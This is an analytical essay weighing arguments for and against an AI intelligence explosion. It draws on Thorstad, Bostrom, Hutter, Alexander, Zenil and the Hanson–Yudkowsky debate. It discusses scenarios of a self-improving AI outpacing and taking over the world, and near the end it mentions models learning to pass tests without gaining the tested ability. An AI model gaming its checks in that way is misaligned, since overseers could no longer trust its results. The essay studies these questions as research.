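In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds "exactly zero instances" of what Good described, sixty years after Good's paper. He reports that experiments on self-improvement have produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. He also argues that people, rather than AI models, conceived every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025. Believers often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. El Louadi answers that after sixty years without an instance, we should make a "Bayesian update" and become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

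A Bayesian update shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis better predicted what happened. If two hypotheses predicted it equally well, there is nothing to update. Suppose someone claims that a match will light if you strike it, and the match has lain unlit in its box for sixty years. Nobody has struck it, so it would have stayed unlit whether it was dry or damp, and the sixty years are not evidence for or against the claim.

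The conditional claim is that an explosion would follow if AI came to do most AI research. Sixty years without one are not evidence for or against the claim, because people who accept it and people who reject it both expect no explosion until AI does most of the research. El Louadi's evidence that people still make the important discoveries weakens his case here, because the more of the research people do, the further we are from the conditions that would test the claim.

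Forecasts can be tested against what has happened so far. Suppose two theories seemed equally likely in 1965, one giving an explosion a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2025 and the other 5 per cent. Since no explosion happened, the second theory predicted the outcome almost twice as well, and the probability of the first should fall from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. Good's guess of 1978 and Yudkowsky's prediction of 2021 did worse still, because both men named a date that passed without an explosion. But the lack of an explosion so far is no evidence against a theory on which nothing could happen before the 2030s.

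El Louadi's point about experiments that level off is more relevant, because these experiments run a small version of the loop. The gains he describes look more like a chain of shrinking improvements than constant ones. But he notes that people set the goals and search methods in such experiments, so the results may be weak evidence about systems that could choose their own.

Two of his graphs are weaker evidence than they look. One shows the "observed" loss of AI models, a measure of their errors, falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025. But El Louadi explains that he calculated this line from the growth in computing power, using a known power law for how much the loss falls as computing power grows. Because the line depends only on computing power, it cannot show whether AI had begun to contribute better ideas.

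The other graph compares yearly spending on research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the gains fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains must shrink as models approach that limit, even if the models are improving faster than ever. El Louadi's evidence also ends in November 2025, before the 2026 measurements that bear on how much AI speeds up AI research.

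### Falsifiability

El Louadi contrasts speculative risks with present harms such as job losses, which he says meet scientific criteria of "demonstrability and falsifiability". Falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's general theory of relativity, for example, implied that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919, and a clearly different result would have counted against the theory.

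"There will be an intelligence explosion some day" does not meet Popper's criterion. However many years pass without one, a believer can say that it is still to come. The science writer Michael Shermer (2012, *In the Year 9595*) gave his own prediction for the singularity, "we are 10 years away … and always will be", to mock forecasts whose date moves whenever it gets close.

One explosion would prove the undated claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, but no amount of waiting could disprove it. The opposite claim, "There will never be an intelligence explosion", can be refuted but not proved, so it is the more scientific of the two by Popper's criterion. That doesn't make it more likely to be true. Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of claim, and he did not think that everything outside science was false or meaningless.

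Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that we can accept or reject a proposition only relative to an agreed experimental procedure, a tolerance for error and a level of confidence. A forecast of an explosion could meet this standard. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2035, AI systems will have produced three new models in a row without human researchers, each in half the time the previous one took, and each at least twice as fast as the last at a published set of research tasks. The forecast would be wrong if this had not happened by then.

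David Thorstad recalls a similar forecast about population in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. The United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Nobody could have taken an infinite population literally, but the forecast was good in Popper's sense because anyone could check it by counting people, and the count departed from the model's curve long before 2026.

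A conditional claim can also have a deadline, for instance that AI progress will be ten times faster within two years of AI doing nine-tenths of the research. We could begin to test that claim once AI was doing that much. A forecast that gives only a probability is harder to refute, because a 30 per cent chance of an explosion by 2035 is compatible with either outcome. We would have to judge the forecaster on many forecasts of this kind, and only a few of them could be about intelligence explosions.

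### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require such unusual growth that believers need strong evidence for it now, and that they don't have that evidence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period through self-improvement, and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He says most advocates imagine machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human.

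Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would take twenty years. Most authors therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in a finite time. Thorstad cites a model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and would become infinite at 18 months.

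How fast an intelligence explosion must be depends on the definition. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so a thousandfold rise in twenty years would be fast enough for him. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris says the singularity hypothesis gives AI "years or months at the most". Someone could accept everything Thorstad says against growth within months and still expect what Chalmers describes.

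#### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By this he means claims with a low prior probability, which is their probability before we look at the evidence for them. The principle is a rule of reasoning, not an empirical finding, and it helps him only if the prior is low. If it is low because of his other four reasons, he has counted them twice. If it is low because such growth has been rare in the past, we need to know which past cases are comparable.

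Thorstad's other reasons are mostly empirical. One is that good ideas become harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

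This evidence is strong but not decisive, because AI could multiply the number of researchers, and enough of them could produce more in total even if each one produced less. Thorstad himself notes that some arguments for an explosion already build falling research productivity into their models. The dispute is then about whether research effort would grow faster than the problems get harder.

His next reason is bottlenecks. Speeding up most parts of an algorithm helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the running time. If nine-tenths of the running time drops to nothing and the last tenth stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, which people cannot make thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good reason to doubt an explosion within days, but a weaker reason to doubt a large speed-up,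 since a tenfold gain would already be large.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits guarantee that growth will stop at some point, but they would prevent an explosion only if it stopped before machines became far more intelligent than humans, which Chalmers thinks unlikely.

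Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many readers will find hard to believe.

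Part of this argument is conceptual. The straight lines for chess and Go show progress in Elo points, and a steady gain in Elo means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites believers to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and those odds are such a measure. He could fairly reply that a program with a thousand times better odds is not a thousand times more intelligent. But then the disagreement is about what "more intelligent" means, which data on chess cannot resolve.

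#### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's ratio

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers concentrates on the example of Turing and the average person. He objects that it is a single data point from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is no guide to later rounds of self-improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves.

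These objections succeed against the example. They leave open whether the proportionality thesis, which the example was supposed to support, is true.

Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He says that the speed at which machine intelligence improves depends on a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Different assumptions about the two lead to very different kinds of growth.

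| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Rises in proportion to intelligence | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Constant | Exponential |
| Constant | Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Hyperbolic |

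In the last row, effort is cI and recalcitrance is 1/I, where I is intelligence and c is a constant, so intelligence grows at the rate cI². Starting from I₀, it reaches infinity at time 1/(cI₀). The case for an explosion therefore depends on the reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall, or at least to stay low.

Thorstad finds five suggestions in Bostrom's book for why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, would stay low. Three describe improvements that Thorstad thinks are plausible but too small to produce an explosion: refining the first brain emulation, training systems on more data, and running them on better hardware. Bostrom imagines, for example, a system that absorbs the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. This answer is not fully convincing, because no single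 person has read the whole library.

The two remaining suggestions are that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that systems might become good enough at general reasoning to work on themselves. Thorstad says these restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without giving evidence for it. His complaint here is the same as Floridi's, that a single insight could produce superintelligence but we have no reason to think it will.

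Bostrom also offers historical evidence that recalcitrance falls. If people have put a roughly constant effort into improving computers, and capacity has doubled every 18 months, then recalcitrance must have been falling in inverse proportion to capacity, as in the fourth row of the table. Once machines add their own growing effort, the last row applies. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. By one estimate, the research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

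That conclusion depends on the unit. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, but the estimate is of effort per doubling. Capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. The last doubling supplied half the final total, so it added roughly 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell about 80,000-fold. If we measured intelligence in transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and intelligence in the model would still reach infinity.

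Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore rests on his other point, that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware. If intelligence goes up by one unit each time hardware doubles, the effort per unit has risen eighteen-fold, and Thorstad is right. We could also choose a scale on which intelligence does rise in proportion to hardware, but how much more research AI would do with twice as many chips is an empirical question. If doubling its chips let a company run twice as many useful AI researchers, optimization power would rise with hardware, however we measured intelligence.

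#### How much evidence is enough

Thorstad writes that it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false, but his arguments mainly show that two well-known defences of it are weak. A weak defence gives us little reason to change the probability we assigned to the hypothesis beforehand, so we end up with a low probability only if we started with one. People who disagree about the prior can therefore accept most of his criticisms and still disagree about the conclusion.

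How much evidence we should ask for also depends on what we want to do. Chalmers argued in 2012 that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would make it worthwhile for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. Thorstad gives no figure for his low confidence in the hypothesis, so he could agree. But he also says that belief in the hypothesis has helped to move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI. A chance high enough to justify the time of a hundred researchers may be too low to justify redirecting that money.

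## Mathematical proofs about self-improving systems

Thorstad asks believers in an intelligence explosion for more evidence. A few researchers have instead looked for proofs, using computability theory and information theory. A proof guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions hold. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, assumes a flat surface, so it gives the wrong lengths for the sides of a right triangle drawn on a globe. For each proof about self-improvement, we therefore have to ask whether a real AI laboratory meets the assumptions.

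### Speed, intelligence and the top of the scale

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter agrees with almost everything in Chalmers's 2010 paper but thinks it leaves unclear what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Like Chalmers, he doesn't assume that a faster program is a more intelligent one, so he distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources.

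Hutter imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants are software, perhaps scans of human brains. He assumes that a computer could simulate everything in nature, including people, though he says few of his points depend on this. Suppose the whole simulation doubles in speed. The inhabitants think twice as fast, but everything around them also runs twice as fast, so they notice nothing. If they had a window onto our world, they would see it slow down.

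People outside the simulation would see it speed up. For a while they could record events and replay them slowly, but eventually their equipment would fall behind. Hutter suspects that the activity would then look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Neither they nor the people inside would observe an intelligence explosion, and he asks whether one would have happened.

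The owners could instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. No individual would become more intelligent, but the society might produce more inventions each year. It might also act as a single, more intelligent being, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter doubts that this holds for societies of every size, since he sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and its quality.

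An AI laboratory's systems work in our world, not in a sealed simulation, so people can time them. The systems would also notice that they were faster than their surroundings. To an AI researcher that thought a hundred times faster than a person, a week-long experiment would feel like almost two years. Hutter expects an agent that is faster than its surroundings to make better decisions, because it can think more about each observation, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with so little information. An explosion that nobody could observe is therefore a puzzle about simulated worlds, and doesn't show that a laboratory's progress would be impossible to measure.

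Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. It does in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player never loses and more computing power cannot improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No practical computer could do this, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching perfection.

For the world in general, he uses a behavioural measure he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg. An agent's score is its average success across all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real agents could only approach it.

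Hutter writes that, at face value, this upper bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But he notes that we could rescale a score I as 1/(1 − I). A score of 0.9 then becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the rescaled score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. For chess, he finds the original scale more natural, because a program that gains 0.001 is only slightly better. He adds, however, that a tiny lead among very advanced agents might decide which one survives, as a fraction of a second decides a race.

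The upper bound also comes partly from how the measure works, because an average of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. As with physical limits, the important question is how far below the top people are, and we cannot learn this from the mathematics. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but says he cannot rule it out.

### What a designer can know about its successor

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) reaches the stronger conclusion that, under his assumptions, a machine cannot design even one machine more intelligent than itself.

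His agents are like machines locked in an empty room forever, stating only mathematical facts. They make no mistakes, and they draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. They are also "mechanical", meaning a computer program could list everything they know.

Alexander measures an agent's intelligence with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω × 2, ω² and others. He represents each ordinal as a computer program. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that goes on printing all of these for ever stands for ω. Writing programs for still larger ordinals requires spotting patterns and generalising from them,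 so he thinks ordinals are a reasonable measure of intelligence. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it can recognise as standing for ordinals.

Suppose that machine A designs machine B, knows B's complete code, and knows that B never asserts anything false. Alexander proves that A must be at a higher level than B:

1. A can write a program that prints every ordinal program that B will ever recognise.
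2. Because A knows that B is never wrong, A knows that everything this program prints stands for an ordinal.
3. A therefore knows that the new program also stands for an ordinal, one larger than any that B recognises.

A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so there can be no infinite series of machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander points out that this second result does not involve his measure, so it applies even if you think ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence.

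In Alexander's model everyone has unlimited time, so a designer can do anything that its design can do. The designer also knows that the design is reliable, and this knowledge puts the designer ahead. The theorem is consistent with people often building machines that outperform them, because people have limited time. The engineers who wrote Deep Blue knew its code but could not play chess nearly as well as it did. With unlimited time and patience, they could have worked through the program by hand and played the same moves.

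The model therefore leaves out speed. A new machine could find in an afternoon what its designer would have needed a thousand years to find, and still be at a lower level than its designer on this measure. A company would call that speedup a huge improvement, and it might bring the next machine much sooner. The model's other assumptions also fit a laboratory badly.

| What the model assumes | What happens in a laboratory |
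|---|---|
| Agents have unlimited time | Results have to arrive within days or months |
| The designer knows its successor's complete code | Developers have the files that make up the model, though they cannot explain in detail how it works |
| The designer knows that its successor never asserts a mathematical falsehood | Models make mistakes, and tests check only some of their answers |
| Agents learn nothing from outside | Developers train models on new data and the results of experiments |

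Alexander anticipates the last difference, that the successor may have learned something since its creation. He replies that we can tell the designer exactly what the successor has observed, and the theorem will apply again. But the theorem then compares the successor with an updated designer, so this year's model could still be more intelligent than last year's model was when it helped design it.

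He also describes an exception, in which two machines each write part of a third machine's code and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would know the complete code, so the theorem would not apply, and the third machine might be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that organisms cannot reproduce asexually for ever. Engineers in a laboratory also write different parts of a system, but they can usually read each other's code.

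The two designers in the exception succeed by knowing less, which shows that the theorem limits what a designer can know about a machine as intelligent as itself, not how intelligent a machine can be. A single designer can also avoid the limit by building a machine without being certain that it is truthful, as laboratories do with every model they release. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion".

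### Self-reference as a threshold

An agent of this kind also cannot know both its own complete code and its own truthfulness, a result that Alexander credits to William Reinhardt. But a program can have a complete description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system needs such a description to keep improving itself without human help.

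The idea of a threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s he observed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He thought that below a critical size, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, but that above it the process could become "explosive".

Von Neumann designed a machine that could reproduce. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller, and a blueprint of these three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, so the blueprint doesn't need to contain a smaller blueprint of itself, which would need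 to contain another, and so on without end.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene gives the equivalent result for software. Kleene proved that for any procedure that always finishes and turns one program into another, there is a program that behaves exactly the same before and after the procedure is applied to it. This means that we can write a program as if it already had its own source code. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to a procedure that runs a program in simulation for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code. They conclude that there is a program that does all this to itself. The modified program can then do the same, and so on.

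Their "introspection threshold" is the conjecture that only a system built in this way can keep modifying itself. They note that passing the threshold does not guarantee better performance. For example, a program could score itself by counting its lines of code, and modify itself by adding a blank line. Its score would rise with every change, but it would never become better at anything.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether a change to it is an improvement. This limits a laboratory less than it may seem to, because engineers only need tests that are usually right about the changes they are considering.

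Whether a laboratory has passed the threshold depends on what counts as the system. Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because nobody has shown that they have complete access to themselves. They say this is an assessment of how the models work and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. But a coding agent with the right permissions could read a company's training code and start a new training run. The model alone probably lacks a complete description of itself, but if the system includes the company's computers and all the agents working on them, the description is in the company's files. Kleene's theorem does not determine where to draw the boundary. If people still do part of the work, as Ord's wide definition of recursive self-improvement allows, the conjecture does not apply.

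### Closed and open loops

The program that counts its own lines goes wrong because nothing outside it checks the score. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) studies this problem in language models. In a closed loop, a model trains on its own output, and its only standard of success is agreement with itself. In an open loop, something the model does not control, such as an experiment or a proof checker, can show that it is wrong.

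The main limit on closed loops is the data processing inequality. Suppose that a fact about the world, M, affects some data, X, and that someone produces a text, Y, using only X. The inequality is

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Processing the data can lose information about M, but cannot add any.

Suppose a reporter writes down three facts about a council meeting: whether the vote passed, whether the mayor came and whether the public could attend. If each was equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the notes contain three bits of information. An editor's summary mentions only the vote and the mayor, which leaves two bits. A colleague who has seen only the summary shortens it to the result of the vote, which leaves one. Anyone rebuilding the full story from this last version can write a convincing sentence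 about the mayor, but will be right only half the time.

If the colleague calls the town hall, she can recover the lost facts. The inequality still holds, but it no longer limits what she can learn, because she now has a source besides the summary.

The inequality also doesn't limit what someone can work out from information they already have. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take enormous computation. Zenil accepts this, and says two methods can obey the same limit while one makes far better predictions. He also notes that a program can improve by playing against itself because the rules of the game still determine who wins, so he doesn't count self-play as a closed loop.

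#### What happens to a model trained on its own output

Zenil calculates what happens in a simple closed loop. A model gives several possible answers with different probabilities. We draw N answers from it, and the next model gives each answer as often as it appeared in the sample. If N were infinite, the next model would be identical to the first, so nothing would improve or decay. With a finite sample, rare answers sometimes don't appear, and an answer that disappears cannot come back.

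He measures diversity by the chance that two answers drawn from the model will differ. On average, each round multiplies this chance by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of answers sampled in that round. With 100 answers a round, about 37 per cent of the original diversity would remain after 100 rounds. With a million, the loss would be about 0.01 per cent. If the sample started at 100 and doubled every round, the expected loss would never exceed 2 per cent, however long the loop ran. The theorem guarantees that some diversity is lost, but the amount depends on the sample size.

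Losing diversity is harmless if a model keeps only the right answers, but a closed loop has no tendency to do so. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer otherwise. After enough rounds it will always give the same answer, which has a 60 per cent chance of being right, so on average the model is no more accurate than before.

An experiment in the paper compares closed and open loops. Zenil used 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. Three programs were given the first eight digits of a sequence and searched for its rule, adding one digit to their evidence in each of 14 rounds. One program added its own prediction, another received a true digit from a random position, and the third received a true digit from the position it was most uncertain about.

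| Where the new digits came from | Accuracy on later digits | Rules found, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own predictions | 53.8% | 1 |
| True digits at random positions | 99.0% | 42 |
| True digits where it was most uncertain | 100% | 48 |

All three programs agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement could not show which of them were improving. The result was nearly inevitable, because two of the programs received 14 extra facts and the other received none. It clearly illustrates the difference between open and closed loops, but does not show how well an open loop would work on a harder problem.

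#### Compression and Solomonoff induction

Zenil also objects to expecting an explosion from language models. Developers train them mainly to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Better predictions let the text be stored in less space, so some researchers regard this training as a form of compression, and even of understanding. Zenil replies that this kind of compression is lossy, meaning it discards detail, and that a model can compress well without finding the process that produced the data.

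He contrasts it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data. Each program gets a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. If you see 2, 4, 6, 8, a short program that prints the even numbers gets much more weight than a long one that prints these four numbers and then something arbitrary. Computers can't carry out the full method, but they can approximate it by searching short programs.

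In a test with 48 hidden rules, Zenil showed several methods the first 16 digits and asked for the next 64. A small neural network got 54.4 per cent right, barely better than guessing. A method that weighted short programs more heavily got 65.4 per cent, but one that gave equal weight to every rule on its list that fitted the digits got 74.8 per cent. The advantage came from searching a list of possible rules that included the right one, which a laboratory doing new research does not have.

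Zenil also tested 26 existing language models as predictors of digits and compared them with a mixture of methods that gives one-tenth of its weight to simple digit counting. Such a mixture always assigns a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that digit counting assigns it. Every language model fell below this minimum on at least one sequence, and even the best assigned one sequence a probability about 23 times lower. This is evidence that the models do not behave like that mixture, but Zenil says it does not constrain larger systems that use such models as components. He also does not show that a system has to resemble Solomonoff induction to design a better system.

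#### Whether a laboratory is a closed loop

Zenil says a system would count against his view if it kept making externally verifiable discoveries in changing fields while only learning to match its data, without building models of how things work or having anything independent to check it. This makes his view testable, but few systems could count against it, because he allows that a language model that learned to build and check such models would have everything he requires. If a laboratory's language models caused an explosion by writing code and running tests, that would be compatible with his thesis.

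Laboratories already run open loops when they time new code to see if it is faster, give proofs to proof checkers and collect new data. Zenil lists similar examples and says that none of them is closed in the sense that matters. Outside checks can also fail if a model learns to pass a test without gaining the ability the test was meant to measure, and this risk grows if AI systems write more of the tests. Zenil thinks that keeping the checks independent may be harder than thinking of improvements.

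His change of mind shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, he claimed to prove that collapse "must occur" in self-improving models. He assumed that an autonomous system would learn from its own output, with the share of outside data in its training falling towards zero. In the revised version he rejects that assumption, because a system that works without people can still get outside data by running experiments.

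It also shows that a model can keep improving even if the share of outside data falls towards zero. If we ignore sampling errors, each round of training removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the share of outside data in that round. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error always remains.

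The data processing inequality holds in both the first version and the revised one. Zenil changed his conclusion because he changed his view of what a self-improving system would be like. Once there is a proof, the dispute is about whether its assumptions hold. Settling that here means finding out how much laboratories learn from outside their models and how reliable their tests are.

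## Historical comparisons and the choice of reference class

Proofs about idealised machines are little help in predicting how fast a real laboratory's systems would improve, so some writers look to history instead. Economies have sped up, sciences have matured and brains have grown, and any of these might resemble a loop in which AI improves AI. But we first have to decide which cases are similar enough to use.

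### Forecasting from similar cases

People often forecast better when they look at past cases than when they think hard about the present one. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they answered "one day before deadline". Their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had ignored their plans and assumed that this essay would go like the others.

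Forecasters take what they call the outside view when they predict from a set of past cases, which is known as the reference class. An inside view starts from the details of the case at hand.

The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many classes, which can give different forecasts. Suppose an insurer is estimating the chance that a house will burn down this year. The house has a thatched roof, its owner is a retired firefighter, and the village has not had a fire for decades. Records can show how often houses in each of these groups burn, but not which group to use. With enough records, the insurer could look only at houses that share all three features, but if the records cover just three or four fires, the insurer has to judge what causes fires.

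Yudkowsky compares three proposed reference classes for forecasting an intelligence explosion. The first comes from taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, the second from the economist Robin Hanson, and the third from Yudkowsky himself.

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Religious prophecies, such as the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | Nothing happens |
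| New modes of economic growth | Animal brains, early humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Changes in how design works | The origin of life, the start of human design | A break so large that forecasts based on past trends look timid |

Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis". He points out that whatever happens, people can say afterwards that it resembled the cases in one row and not the others. Everyone knows the past cases, so more facts about them won't settle the disagreement.

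The list of members in a reference class can also be misleading. Taw put the success rate of beliefs in a new world at zero, but the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a new kind of bomb. Either his forecast counts as such a belief and the rate is above zero, or we need a reason to group forecasts about AI with Daniel's rather than with Szilard's.

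### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence could bring enormous acceleration. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which he called going "foom". Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. They also disagreed about what kind of reasoning could settle the question.

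Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools have always helped improve other tools, but that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. At most three have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

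Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

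Yudkowsky answered that human brains did once take over the world, and that we should ask why they succeeded and Engelbart failed. His explanation was mainly "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself. Engelbart's mouse did not change the brain of the person holding it, whereas an AI might rewrite the program that does its thinking. Engelbart's example shows that quickly using tools to build better tools isn't enough for a takeover, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the toolmakers could also improve their own minds.

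#### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's forecast of a faster economy came from a small set of historical figures, which Yudkowsky quotes.

| Start | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 550 million BC | Size of animal brains | 34 million years |
| 2 million BC | Number of human hunters | 230,000 years |
| 4700 BC | Number of farmers | 860 years |
| About 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

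According to Yudkowsky, Hanson extrapolated that the next growth mode would double the economy every one to two weeks. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 150 at the first transition, 270 at the next and, if we use today's 15 years, 57 at the last. Simply dividing 15 years by these factors gives between 3 and 14 weeks instead. People who agree on the reference class therefore still have to choose how to extrapolate from it.

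The measure in the table also changes, from brain size to population to economic output. These quantities belong in one series only if they all measure the same underlying growth, which is a theoretical claim.

#### Tested abstractions or a causal model

Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI had no close precedent, so he proposed reasoning about its causes. He called this approach the "weak inside view." When the causes of a trend are changing, a forecaster using this approach looks at the largest changes and predicts roughly what they will do, without giving dates or growth rates.

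Hanson replied that analogy and causal modelling are only two of many ways to use abstractions, meaning general concepts that apply to many cases. He preferred concepts from the study of economic growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky preferred "optimization", a concept that covers both natural selection and human engineering. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson added that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always make sense of it with concepts we learned from older things. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he warned that abstractions get less testing in informal conversation than in academic work.

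Hanson's approach leads to testable claims. He listed factors that affect how far the leading competitor pulls ahead, such as how much information leaks to rivals and how many standards competitors share. He thought farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more. If he is right, we can learn something about the chance of a runaway AI by measuring how quickly AI companies copy each other's methods.

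But economists tested these abstractions on economies in which human brains did all the research. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky uses sleep to show how comparisons weaken as the cases become less alike. If we have watched many people sleep for eight hours, we can expect the next person to do the same. We should be less sure about a cat, and we learn very little about death. He compares the students' essays to balls from one barrel, because roughly the same causes are at work each time. Hanson has only four growth modes, and they differ greatly from one another.

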